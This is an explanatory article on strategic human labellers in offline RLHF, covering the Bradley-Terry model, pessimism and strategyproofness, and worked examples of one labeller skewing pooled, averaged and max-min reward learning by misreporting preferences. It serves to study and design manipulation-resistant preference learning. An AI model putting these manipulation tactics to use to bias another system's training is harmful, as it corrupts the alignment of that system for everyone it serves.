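# Strategic labellers in offline RLHF and approximately strategyproof preference learning

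## Preference labels, misreporting and strategyproofness

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. A person called a labeller sees two outputs and says which is better. A learning algorithm uses many such answers to estimate what people value, and developers then train the system to produce more of it. The method suits tasks where most people can tell a better attempt from a worse one but nobody can write down a sensible numerical score, such as writing a good paragraph. RLHF remains the standard approach to aligning the most capable AI models, according to Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*.

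Labellers often disagree, and some may care how the finished system behaves. A labeller who wants a chatbot to favour a particular political narrative may find that false labels push it further in that direction than honest ones would. Most theory of RLHF treats labels as sincere, if noisy. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies strategic labelling in the offline setting, where developers collect all the comparisons before learning from them. It takes its vocabulary from voting theory, where a rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by voting against their real preferences.

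### From comparisons to a policy

Developers start with a language model that has already learned from a large body of text, and fine-tune it on a small set of good example answers. This gives them a starting policy, a policy being the rule by which a system chooses its outputs. They then draw prompts, let the model write several responses to each, and ask labellers to compare the responses. The comparisons train a reward model, a second network that assigns a number to any response, with higher numbers for the kind of response that labellers prefer. Last, the developers adjust the policy so that its responses earn high numbers. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives the objective of that final stage as

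$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,y)\right] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}),$$

where $s$ is a prompt, $y$ the policy's response and $r$ the reward model's number for it. The term after the minus sign is a penalty, of strength $\lambda$, that grows as the policy moves away from the starting policy. Without it, training tends to find responses that exploit errors in the reward model and score well while being poor. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. It rests on the same statistical model of how people choose, so it leaves open the question of whose preferences should count.

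In offline RLHF, developers choose the prompts, response pairs and number of comparisons in advance, and collect all the labels before learning begins. Training may still generate new responses for the reward model to score, but no labeller sees them. This prevents strategic labellers from observing how the system reacts to a first batch of false labels and adjusting later ones, but it also prevents developers from asking follow-up questions when a labeller's answers look odd. If the fixed pairs do not test some property of the responses, further computation cannot recover what people think of it.

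### A formal model of labelling

Suppose that $k$ labellers each receive $n$ comparisons. A comparison consists of a prompt $s$ and two responses, $a_0$ and $a_1$, and the labeller returns a label $o$: 0 for a preference for $a_0$, 1 for a preference for $a_1$. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that labeller $i$'s reward for a response is a weighted sum of $d$ features of it:

$$r_i(s,a) = \langle \theta_i^*, \phi(s,a) \rangle .$$

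Here $\phi(s,a)$ is the list of feature values, which the algorithm knows and is the same for everyone. The reward parameter $\theta_i^*$ is the list of weights that labeller $i$ puts on those features, and only labeller $i$ knows it. The angle brackets mean multiplying each weight by its feature value and adding the results.

For example, two answers to a medical question might differ in two features, detail and caution. The detailed answer scores 0.9 on detail and 0.2 on caution, and the cautious answer scores 0.3 and 0.4. A labeller with weight 2 on detail and 1 on caution gets a reward of 2.0 from the detailed answer and 1.0 from the cautious one.

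For language models, theorists usually take $\phi$ to be the pretrained network without its last layer, as Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) explain in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. Theorists hold $\phi$ fixed to make the analysis tractable, although developers may keep training it in practice. The linearity assumption is milder than it looks, since Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that rewards need only be linear in the chosen features, and a modeller can add features until they are. However, each added feature raises $d$, which enters the error bounds.

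People do not choose with perfect consistency, so the model makes each choice random. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a labeller prefers $a_0$ depends on the difference in reward through the logistic function:

$$P_\theta(a_0 \succ a_1) = \frac{e^{r(a_0)}}{e^{r(a_0)} + e^{r(a_1)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a_0)-r(a_1))}} .$$

For the labeller above, the difference is 1, and the probability of choosing the detailed answer is about 0.73. A labeller with weights of 4 and 2 has the same relative preferences but chooses the detailed answer 88 per cent of the time. Strength of preference appears in the data only as consistency of choice, so a labeller can seem to care more by choosing more consistently. Adding 10 to both rewards would not change these probabilities, because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Rawat notes that they reveal these differences only for the kinds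 of comparison that the data contain.

The usual way to get from labels back to weights is the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE), the reward parameter under which the observed labels are most probable:

$$\hat\theta_i = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P_\theta(o^{i,j} \mid s^{i,j}, a_0^{i,j}, a_1^{i,j}).$$

If the labeller judges a hundred pairs just like the one above and picks the detailed answer 73 times, the estimated difference in reward is $\ln(73/27)$, or about 0.99, which is close to the true value. But because the two answers differ by +0.6 in detail and −0.2 in caution, these labels can be used to estimate only the combination $0.6\,\theta_{\text{detail}} - 0.2\,\theta_{\text{caution}}$, not the individual weights. Weights of 2 and 1 make it equal 1, and so do weights of 1.5 and −0.5, which would describe a labeller who dislikes caution. Distinguishing these two labellers requires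 pairs in which the differences in detail and caution have another ratio.

With pairs that vary enough, the estimate improves at a known rate. Zhu and colleagues show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma} \le C \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}} .$$

The left-hand side measures the error in the directions that the compared pairs test. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound, but the constant $C$ can be large. In the version that Kleine Buening and colleagues use, it contains the factor $2 + e^{LB} + e^{-LB}$, where $B$ caps the length of the reward parameter and $L$ that of the feature vector. This factor is about 5 when $LB = 1$ and about 150 when $LB = 5$. It grows because the size of a reward difference is hard to estimate when people nearly always choose the same way.

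So far the system has received one prompt and given one response, which doesn't affect what comes next. This setting is called a contextual bandit. Modelling a robot, or an agent that works through a task in several steps, requires a Markov decision process, in which each action changes the state the system faces next. Labellers then compare trajectories, which are sequences of $H$ steps, and a trajectory's reward is the sum of the rewards at each step. When $H=1$, the process is a contextual bandit. Kleine Buening and colleagues state their results for both settings, with nearly the same proofs, and the bandit is enough to follow the arguments.

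### What counts as a misreport

An honest labeller's answers are random draws from the Bradley-Terry model at the true parameter $\theta_i^*$. In the model of Kleine Buening and colleagues, a labeller who misreports draws them at some other parameter $\tilde\theta_i$ instead. The prompts and the pairs of responses stay exactly as they were:

$$\tilde o^{i,j} \sim P_{\tilde\theta_i}(\cdot \mid s^{i,j}, a_0^{i,j}, a_1^{i,j}).$$

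For example, the labeller with weights of 2 and 1 might answer as if the weights were 2 and −1, pretending to dislike caution. The detailed answer then appears to be better by 1.4 instead of 1, and it wins 80 per cent of the comparisons instead of 73. An honest person could have given any one of these labels, so the misreporting shows only in their frequencies.

What the labeller wants from the lie is a better policy by their own lights. Their utility is the expected reward, under the true parameter, of what the final policy does:

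$$J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\left[r_i(s,\pi(s))\right],$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts that the system will meet. The model contains no payments for labels. Nor do labellers mind whether the estimated reward function resembles their own, except in so far as it changes the policy.

The definition works ex ante, so the labeller chooses a parameter and the theory compares expected utilities before any labels are randomly generated. Kleine Buening and colleagues chose not to let labellers look at their honest labels and flip the inconvenient ones, because this would blur the line between manipulation and the correction of noise. The honest labeller above picks the guarded answer in about 27 cases out of 100, against their own reward function. Flipping a few of those labels may well serve the labeller's interests, but it looks more like correcting a mistake than lying.

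This choice limits lies to those that some reward parameter could generate. No parameter fits a labeller who consistently prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because the three differences in reward would all have to be positive and also add up to zero. A guarantee against misreported parameters therefore does not automatically cover every string of labels that a person could enter.

Wojtowicz and colleagues make a different simplification by assuming that people report their parameters directly. Their theory therefore involves no noisy labels or estimation, and concerns only the rule for combining the reports. A rule that is strategyproof in that setting can stop being strategyproof when an algorithm has to infer the parameters from a finite number of comparisons.

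### Strategyproofness and welfare

Write $\mathcal{D}_i^*$ for the data that labeller $i$ produces honestly, $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}_i$ for the data under a misreport, $\mathcal{D}_{-i}$ for everyone else's data, and $\hat\pi(\mathcal{D})$ for the policy that an algorithm learns from data $\mathcal{D}$. The algorithm is strategyproof if, for every labeller, every misreport and every $\mathcal{D}_{-i}$,

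$$\mathbb{E}\left[J_i(\hat\pi(\mathcal{D}_i^*, \mathcal{D}_{-i}))\right] \ge \mathbb{E}\left[J_i(\hat\pi(\tilde{\mathcal{D}}_i, \mathcal{D}_{-i}))\right].$$

Strategyproofness means that honest labelling serves a labeller at least as well as any misreport, whatever the other labellers report. This must hold even when everybody else is lying, so a labeller can decide what to report without predicting what the others will do. Under a weaker requirement, honesty would have to be best only when everyone else is honest. Truth-telling would then be an equilibrium, but a few dishonest labellers could give the others a reason to misreport too.

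An algorithm is $\varepsilon$-strategyproof, or approximately strategyproof, if a misreport can gain a labeller at most $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[J_i(\hat\pi(\tilde{\mathcal{D}}_i, \mathcal{D}_{-i}))\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[J_i(\hat\pi(\mathcal{D}_i^*, \mathcal{D}_{-i}))\right] \le \varepsilon .$$

If $\varepsilon = 0.3$, a labeller who can expect a reward of 1.0 from honest labelling cannot raise the expected reward above 1.3 by misreporting. Whether a gain of 0.3 is small depends on the range of rewards. The hope is that labellers will not bother to work out a lie that gains them very little, but no theorem proves this assumption about their behaviour.

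"Approximately strategyproof" can also refer to different guarantees. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), a paper on representing groups in proportion to their size, likewise proves a bound on the gain from misreporting. But it defines a group's utility as the probability that the policy assigns to the group's favourite response, and the bound holds in equilibrium, not against arbitrary behaviour by the other groups.

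Strategyproofness alone is easy to achieve. An algorithm that ignores the labels and always returns the same policy is strategyproof, since no lie changes anything, and it is also useless. The other yardstick is social welfare, the average of the labellers' utilities:

$$W(\pi) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} J_i(\pi).$$

Suppose a second labeller puts weight −2 on detail and 1 on caution, and so gets −1.6 from the detailed answer and −0.2 from the guarded one. The first labeller gets 2.0 and 1.0 from the same answers, so average welfare is 0.2 for the detailed answer and 0.4 for the guarded one. If these are the only possible policies, the guarded one is best.

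The suboptimality of a policy is the welfare it forgoes in comparison with the best policy $\pi^*$:

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\pi) = W(\pi^*) - W(\pi).$$

An algorithm that settled on the detailed answer would have a suboptimality of 0.2. The approximation ratio expresses the same shortfall as a proportion,

$$\alpha(\pi) = \frac{W(\pi)}{W(\pi^*)},$$

and comes to one half. Suboptimality is the sturdier of the two measures. Raising every reward by 1 would leave it at 0.2 but lift the ratio from 0.5 to about 0.86, and comparisons alone cannot reveal where the zero point of reward lies.

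Using an average requires two further assumptions. One, which Kleine Buening and colleagues state, is that the labellers represent the population the system will serve. The other is that rewards are comparable between people, so that somebody with weights of 4 and 2 counts twice as much as somebody with weights of 2 and 1. In the published version of their paper, Kleine Buening and colleagues call truthful reporting "incentive alignment" and maximising welfare "policy alignment", and argue that the two conflict.

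### Coverage and pessimism

How well an algorithm can do by either yardstick depends on which pairs the labellers compared. Take labeller $i$'s comparison number $j$, subtract the feature values of the second response from those of the first, and call the resulting list of differences $v_j$. The matrix

$$\Sigma_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j v_j^{\top}$$

summarises the differences that labeller $i$ has judged. Let $z_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}[\phi(s,\pi(s))]$ be the average features of what policy $\pi$ produces. Labeller $i$'s data then cover that policy to the degree

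$$\|z_\pi\|_{\Sigma_i^{-1}} = \sqrt{z_\pi^{\top}\,\Sigma_i^{-1} z_\pi} .$$

A small coefficient means good coverage. Suppose the responses differ only by one unit of detail in 99 per cent of the comparisons, and only by one unit of caution in the remaining 1 per cent. The coefficient is about 1 for a policy whose output has one unit of detail and no caution, and 10 for a policy whose output has one unit of caution and no detail.

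Optimal-policy coverage is the coefficient of the best policy, $\pi^*$, and uniform coverage is the largest coefficient of any policy, $\kappa_i = \max_\pi \|z_\pi\|_{\Sigma_i^{-1}}$. If the detailed policy in this example is best, optimal-policy coverage is about 1 while uniform coverage is at least 10. Guarantees about welfare often need only optimal-policy coverage. Incentives are harder to control, because misreporting may move the system towards a policy far from the best one. Labellers cannot change coverage by misreporting, because it depends on the pairs and not on the labels.

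Pessimism is a way of coping with poor coverage. Instead of relying on the MLE alone, the algorithm keeps a confidence set, that is, all the parameters that lie close enough to the MLE to be plausible:

$$C_i = \left\{\theta : \|\hat\theta_i - \theta\|_{\Sigma_i} \le f \right\}, \qquad f \approx \sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}} .$$

It then chooses the policy that does best under the worst parameter in the set. With a single labeller this means

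$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\theta\in C_i} \langle\theta, z_\pi\rangle = \arg\max_\pi \left( \langle\hat\theta_i, z_\pi\rangle - f\,\|z_\pi\|_{\Sigma_i^{-1}} \right),$$

so each policy pays a fine in proportion to its coverage coefficient. Continue the example with estimated weights of 1.0 on detail and 1.2 on caution, and let $f$ be 0.1. Going by the estimates alone, the cautious policy wins by 1.2 to 1.0. After the fine it has 0.2 and the detailed policy has 0.9. The data say so little about caution that its apparent advantage could easily be an accident.

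Zhu and colleagues prove that, in some problems, the policy that maximises the estimated reward has an expected suboptimality of at least 0.1 no matter how many comparisons the labellers supply. Under the same coverage assumption, the suboptimality of the pessimistic policy shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$. They also suggest that regularisation during policy training, such as the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, can serve the same purpose as pessimism in practice. All of this assumes honest labels, because if a labeller misreports, the confidence set will centre on the false parameter.

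### Four kinds of misleading label

Labels may mislead for reasons other than strategic misreporting, and the remedies differ. The most benign reason is honest disagreement. The two labellers with opposite weights on detail will usually give opposite labels to the same pair, and both are telling the truth. An algorithm will wrongly treat their disagreement as noise if it assumes a single reward parameter for everybody.

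Careless labelling produces labels that reflect no stable preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or make up an opinion on the spot. In their analysis of two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent labellers reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved the mean rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Such errors do not cancel out, but some of the change may have come from removing people who hold different views. Ghafouri and colleagues add that consistency checks cannot detect when labellers interpret a question differently. If one person reads "helpful" as "informative" and another reads it as "emotionally supportive", both can be perfectly consistent while answering different questions.

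Self-interested misreporting would pass a consistency check too. A labeller who feigns a dislike of caution does so on every pair, so the labels look just like those of a sincere person with other tastes. It therefore helps to distinguish effort from honesty, since either can be present without the other. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan treat them as separate aspects of a labeller's strategy in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*. The theory does not establish how often real labellers misreport for strategic reasons, which is an empirical question.

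Unlike a strategic labeller, a saboteur wants to damage the system. Research on corrupted feedback therefore assumes that an adversary may alter some fraction of the data arbitrarily, by flipping labels or, in some models, also by changing the compared outputs. Strategyproofness offers little protection against sabotage because it removes the incentive to lie only for people who want a policy that suits them. It also does not remove anyone's influence, so a labeller whose true preferences oppose everyone else's can lower average welfare while labelling honestly.

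## How one labeller can manipulate existing RLHF methods

Developers can pool labels from many people and fit a single reward model, or they can estimate each labeller's reward parameter separately and look for a policy that suits the group. Labellers can gain by misreporting under both approaches. Examples with two or three labellers are enough to prove this, because a single profitable lie shows that a rule is not strategyproof.

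### One reward model for everybody

The standard practice is to pool all the labels. The reward model receives a prompt and a response but not the labeller's identity, so it has to give a single score to a response that some people like and others dislike. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out how those scores rank the responses.

Let $p(a,c)$ be the share of comparisons between outputs $a$ and $c$ that $a$ wins, counting all labellers together. Suppose that the data are unlimited, that every pair of outputs appears equally often, and that the reward model can give each output any number it needs. At the maximum likelihood estimate, the fitted rewards $\hat r$ then satisfy, for every output $a$,

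$$\sum_{c \neq a} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat r(a)-\hat r(c))}} = \sum_{c\neq a} p(a,c).$$

The right-hand side counts the wins of $a$ in the data, and the left-hand side counts the wins the fitted model predicts. Adding one half to both sides, as if $a$ had also been compared with itself and tied, makes the left-hand side the same increasing function of $\hat r(a)$ for every output $a$. An output with more wins must therefore have a higher fitted reward.

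Ranking candidates by their total wins is a voting rule called the Borda count. A voter who ranks four candidates gives them 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, one for each rival the candidate beats on that ballot. Pooled RLHF therefore trains the system towards the Borda winner, whether or not the developers intend it. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voting theorists already knew voters can gain by misreporting their preferences under this rule.

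To see how, take four outputs and three labellers who always choose the output they rank higher.

| Labeller | Ranking | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | A, B, C, D | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | B, A, C, D | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | B, A, D, C | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 7 | 8 | 2 | 1 |

B wins by one point. Labeller 1 prefers A, so they label as if their ranking were A, C, D, B. A still has 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 points, but B drops to 0 + 3 + 3 = 6, so A wins. C rises only to 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 and D to 1 + 0 + 1 = 2.

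Labeller 1 told no lie about A and B. The honest labels and the false ones both put A ahead of B, and B still wins two thirds of the comparisons between them. The false labels concern only how B compares with C and D, which nobody expects to win. By placing C and D between A and B, the labeller makes a mild preference for A look like a strong one. Solving the equation above for the false labels gives fitted rewards of about 1.04 for A, 0.60 for B, −0.60 for C and −1.04 for D. The reward model then predicts that A beats B 61 per cent of the time, although A won only 33 per cent of those comparisons. (With the honest labels, A and B never lose to C or D, and their fitted rewards would grow without limit. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large rewards, which prevents this and leaves the Borda order intact.)

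If the features are rich enough to distinguish the four outputs, some reward parameter generates the false ranking, so the ranking fits Kleine Buening and colleagues' definition of a misreport.

Real pipelines meet the theorem's conditions only roughly, though this does not make pooling strategyproof. Developers usually draw the responses from a model, so some kinds appear much more often than others, and a reward model with few features cannot give every output its own score. Either can make the fitted order differ from the Borda order. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, add that a language model's possible outputs form a vast space rather than a short list of candidates, so results about elections are suggestive for RLHF but not decisive.

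A labeller who follows the Bradley-Terry model can also lie in a simpler way. Somebody who slightly prefers one output will honestly choose it in, say, 56 per cent of comparisons, and can give it more wins by choosing it every time. This lie works only when honest labels are noisy. Wojtowicz and colleagues find that pooled RLHF even becomes strategyproof in a limit where labels are deterministic, provided that the system samples outputs according to the fitted probabilities instead of always picking the top-scoring one.

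### Averaging separately estimated rewards

Pooling also has a drawback when everybody is honest. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a population in which half the people get rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0 from outputs A, B and C, and the other half get 0, 1/2 and 1. In the pooled labels, every output wins half its comparisons. A single reward model therefore cannot identify B as the compromise that gives everybody 1/2, and may select A or C, either of which gives half the population nothing.

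Their remedy is to record who gave each label. The algorithm estimates a reward parameter for each party, which may be a person or a group, and applies pessimism to the welfare of all the parties together. The developers can define welfare as the average reward, the lowest reward or the geometric mean. With the average, the rule is

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \; \min_{\theta_1 \in C_1, \dots, \theta_k \in C_k} \; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^k \langle \theta_i, z_\pi\rangle ,$$

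where $z_\pi$ is again the average feature vector of what policy $\pi$ produces. Kleine Buening and colleagues call this version Pessimistic Social Welfare and prove in their Proposition 3.3 that it is not strategyproof.

Their example has two labellers, with true parameters (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two possible outputs. For every prompt, output $a$ has features (1/2, 1/2) and output $b$ has features (3/4, 0). They assume there are enough comparisons for each confidence set to shrink to the parameter its labeller reported. Pessimism then has no effect, and the rule picks the output with the higher average reported reward.

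| | Output $a$ | Output $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1, honest: (1, 0) | 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2 | 1 × 3/4 + 0 × 0 = 3/4 |
| Labeller 2: (0, 1) | 0 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2 = 1/2 | 0 × 3/4 + 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Average, honest | (1/2 + 1/2) / 2 = 1/2 | (3/4 + 0) / 2 = 3/8 |
| Labeller 1, misreport: (1, −1) | 1 × 1/2 − 1 × 1/2 = 0 | 1 × 3/4 − 1 × 0 = 3/4 |
| Average with the misreport | (0 + 1/2) / 2 = 1/4 | (3/4 + 0) / 2 = 3/8 |

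Honest labels lead to $a$, which gives labeller 1 a reward of 1/2. By pretending to dislike the second feature, labeller 1 makes $a$ look worthless and gets $b$ instead, which gives it a true reward of 3/4. Labeller 2's reward drops from 1/2 to 0, and true average welfare drops from 1/2 to 3/8. Letting the policy randomize between the two outputs would change nothing, since a mixture can never score higher on average than the better output.

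Labeller 1 has to change only a small share of its labels to manipulate the result. It truly prefers $b$ to $a$ by 1/4, so it would honestly choose $b$ in 56 per cent of comparisons. Labeller 2 prefers $a$ by 1/2 and chooses it in 62 per cent. The rule in effect compares these two gaps, so labeller 1 only needs to choose $b$ slightly more than 62 per cent of the time for the rule to favour $b$. The report (1, −1) produces an apparent gap of 3/4, which corresponds to choosing $b$ 68 per cent of the time.

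Many other lies would work. Any report $(x, y)$ with $x - 2y > 2$ wins $b$, including $(3, 0)$. That report only triples the strength of labeller 1's honest preferences, so the labeller does not have to pretend to dislike anything.

Zhong and colleagues now state that their guarantees assume non-strategic feedback, and they cite this result as a limitation. Their welfare bounds hold for honest labellers, but if a labeller lies, the bounds describe how well the policy serves the reported preferences.

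### Protecting the worst-off labeller

Averaging and pooling can both serve a minority poorly. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trained a single reward model on labels from two groups of simulated users with different tastes. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted the second group's choices with 70 per cent accuracy. When the first group was ten times as large, that accuracy fell to 42 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

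MaxMin-RLHF therefore aims at the group that does worst. It sorts labellers into groups with similar labels, fits a reward model to each group, and trains the policy to maximise the lowest group reward:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}\left[r_u(s,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}}).$$

At each training step, the algorithm finds the group $u$ with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the policy in that group's favour. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

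Kleine Buening and colleagues simplify by treating each labeller as a group and leaving out the penalty. They keep the outputs $a$ and $b$ and labeller 1's true parameter of (1, 0), but labeller 2's is now (1/2, 1/2), so labeller 2 cares equally about both features.

| | Output $a$ | Output $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1, honest: (1, 0) | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 | 3/4 + 0 = 3/4 |
| Labeller 2: (1/2, 1/2) | 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 | 3/8 + 0 = 3/8 |
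| Lower of the two, honest | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Labeller 1, misreport: (1, −1) | 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 | 3/4 − 0 = 3/4 |
| Lower of the two with the misreport | 0 | 3/8 |

Under this rule, honest labels lead to $a$ and the same lie leads to $b$, which raises labeller 1's true reward from 1/2 to 3/4. The lie defeats the purpose of the rule, because the lowest true reward falls from 1/2 to 3/8, but it also raises average welfare from 1/2 to 9/16.

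The table assumes that the policy must always give the same output. A language model's policy is a probability distribution over responses, and under a max-min objective mixing can help. If the policy gives $b$ with probability $p$, labeller 1 appears to get $\tfrac34 p$ and labeller 2 gets $\tfrac12 - \tfrac18 p$. The lower of these is highest where they meet, at $p = 4/7$. Labeller 1's true reward is then

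$$\tfrac37 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac47 \times \tfrac34 = \tfrac{9}{14} \approx 0.64,$$

which is less than 3/4 but still better than the honest 1/2. A weak penalty for leaving the starting policy would shift these probabilities only slightly.

When mixing is allowed, labeller 1 can do better by claiming weaker preferences. The report (1/2, −1/2) gives apparent rewards of 0 from $a$ and 3/8 from $b$. Labeller 1 then appears worse off than the other labeller unless the policy always gives $b$, in which case they appear equally well off, so the max-min rule chooses $b$. The same report would fail under Pessimistic Social Welfare against the labeller 2 of the averaging example, because it makes the preference for $b$ look too weak. Labellers gain influence under max-min by appearing badly off, rather than by appearing to care a great deal, as they do under averaging. In the extreme case, a labeller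 who appears to get less than everyone else from every policy decides the outcome alone.

That strategy depends on how the algorithm compares levels of reward between people. The labels don't determine those levels, so a modelling convention sets them. If the convention added 1 to all of labeller 1's rewards, labeller 2 would be worse off than labeller 1 under both outputs, and the report (1, −1) would achieve nothing.

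Grouping labellers also weakens the attack. In the larger experiments of Chakraborty and colleagues, the training data came from 60 simulated users in two equal groups, so each user supplied about a thirtieth of the labels used to train their group's reward model, and a single liar can move such a model only a little. However, the algorithm assigns people to groups by their labels alone, so a labeller can join another group by imitating its members.

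### Caring about a feature that nobody cares about

So far the lies have done limited damage to average welfare. Proposition 3.4 of Kleine Buening and colleagues describes a case in which one labeller destroys almost all the welfare that Pessimistic Social Welfare would otherwise achieve. As before, $B$ caps the length of a reward parameter and $L$ that of a feature vector. Let $\varepsilon$ be a small positive number. There are three features and two outputs:

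$$\phi(a) = \left(\sqrt{L^2-2\varepsilon^2},\,0,\,0\right), \qquad \phi(b) = \left(0,\,\varepsilon,\,\sqrt{L^2-\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

Labeller 1 cares only about the second feature, with weight 1. The other $k-1$ labellers care only about the first feature, with weight $B/(k-1)$ each. No labeller cares about the third feature, which makes up nearly all of output $b$.

If everybody is honest, the average reward from $a$ is

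$$\frac1k \times (k-1) \times \frac{B}{k-1}\sqrt{L^2-2\varepsilon^2} = \frac{B}{k}\sqrt{L^2-2\varepsilon^2},$$

and the average reward from $b$ is only $\varepsilon/k$. The rule chooses $a$, and labeller 1 gets nothing. Now labeller 1 reports $(0, 0, B)$, claiming to care about the third feature as strongly as the model permits. The apparent average reward from $b$ becomes $\frac{B}{k}\sqrt{L^2-\varepsilon^2}$, slightly more than that from $a$. The rule switches to $b$, labeller 1 gets $\varepsilon$, and true average welfare falls to $\varepsilon/k$.

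In an example with eleven labellers, $B = L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ten of the labellers have a weight of 0.1 on the first feature, and output $a$ gives each of them a reward of 0.099. Average welfare is 0.090 under honest labelling. After labeller 1 lies, output $b$ appears to give an average of 0.0905 but really gives 0.009. Labeller 1 gains 0.1, while average welfare falls by 90 per cent. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it would fall by 99 per cent.

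The useless third feature lets labeller 1 get around the cap on parameters. Labeller 1 prefers $b$, but only by 0.1. To win by exaggerating this preference, the labeller would have to report a weight of about 10 on the second feature, but the cap is 1. Output $b$ has so much of the third feature that reporting a weight of 1 on that feature is enough. The false report would also satisfy Zhong and colleagues' assumption that all the parameters lie in a shared space of few dimensions. The honest parameters involve only the first two features and the reported ones only the first and third, so two dimensions suffice in both cases.

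Kleine Buening and colleagues state a larger fall in welfare, from at least $BL - 2\varepsilon$ to at most $\varepsilon$. Their proof adds up the labellers' rewards, although they define welfare as the average. Average welfare in this example falls from about $BL/k$ to $\varepsilon/k$. The proportion lost is the same for the sum and the average, and can be arbitrarily close to 100 per cent, but the absolute loss per person shrinks as the number of labellers grows.

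That holds for any lie by a single self-interested labeller under this rule. Suppose that honest labels lead to $a$ and a lie leads to $b$. For $b to overtake $a$, the liar's apparent preference for $b$ must be at least as large as the others' combined preference for $a$. The cap limits any apparent preference to $2BL$, so the others lose at most $2BL$ in total. The average loss is therefore below $2BL/k$, or 0.002 for a thousand labellers with $B = L = 1$.

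This bound requires the cap, which Zhong and colleagues impose in their algorithm. A plain maximum likelihood estimate has no cap, so if a labeller always chooses $b$ over $a$, the estimated difference in reward is infinite and that labeller outweighs any number of others.

The example also needs the honest majority to have weak preferences. If the ten labellers had weights of 0.2 instead of 0.1, the combined reward from $a$ would be 1.98 and the lie would fail. If labeller 1's true parameter were $(0, 0, B)$, choosing $b$ would be correct, since it would give the higher true average.

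### What the manipulator must know

With only two possible outputs, a labeller needs to know very little about the other labellers. Under averaging, a larger apparent preference for $b$ can help $b$ win and can never make it lose. A labeller who prefers $b$ can therefore claim the largest gap that the cap allows, without knowing whether the lie will be needed. The labeller does need to know how the developers combine the labels, because claiming an intense preference suits averaging, while claiming hardship suits max-min.

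With more outputs, a lie can backfire. Suppose that, under the Borda count, labeller 1 still ranks the outputs A, B, C, D, but the other two rank them B, C, A, D and C, B, A, D. Honest labels give B 2 + 3 + 2 = 7 points, C 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 and A 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. If labeller 1 repeats the earlier trick and reports A, C, D, B, then B falls to 5 and C rises to 7, so labeller 1's third choice wins instead of the second. Labeller 1 needs to know roughly how popular C is to judge whether ranking B last will help.

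Other labellers may also lie. In the averaging example, labeller 2 could respond to labeller 1's report of (1, −1) by reporting (−1, 1), which gives $a$ a reward of 0 and $b$ a reward of −3/4. The average reported rewards are then (0 + 0)/2 = 0 for $a$ and (3/4 − 3/4)/2 = 0 for $b$. The two options tie, so no one can tell from the data that $a$ would have been better for the pair.

Precise manipulation is even harder to plan with language models, because offline labellers cannot see the network's features or how the policy responds to a first attempt. But labellers can exaggerate crudely without knowing either. Someone with a political aim, for example, can choose whichever response favours that aim more in every pair.

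### From the worst case to ordinary cases

Both propositions are existence proofs, so they don't establish how often a labeller with ordinary preferences could gain by lying, or how large the average gain would be. They also don't involve a trained language model, unlike the poisoning experiments, which measure the effect of false labels on one.

A rough calculation suggests that a lone liar has little influence in a large group under averaging with a cap. Suppose that 10,000 labellers' preferences between two outputs are independent draws with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their sum then has a standard deviation of 100. A liar who can shift the sum by 2 changes the winner only if the sum was already within 2 of a tie on the wrong side, which happens about 0.8 per cent of the time. If people lean towards one output by as little as 0.1 on average, the expected sum is 1,000, and a lone liar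 has practically no chance. But a policy makes many choices, and on a thousand unrelated prompts with evenly divided opinion, the same shift could change the winner on about eight. Liars in small groups, or who coordinate with other labellers, have much better odds.

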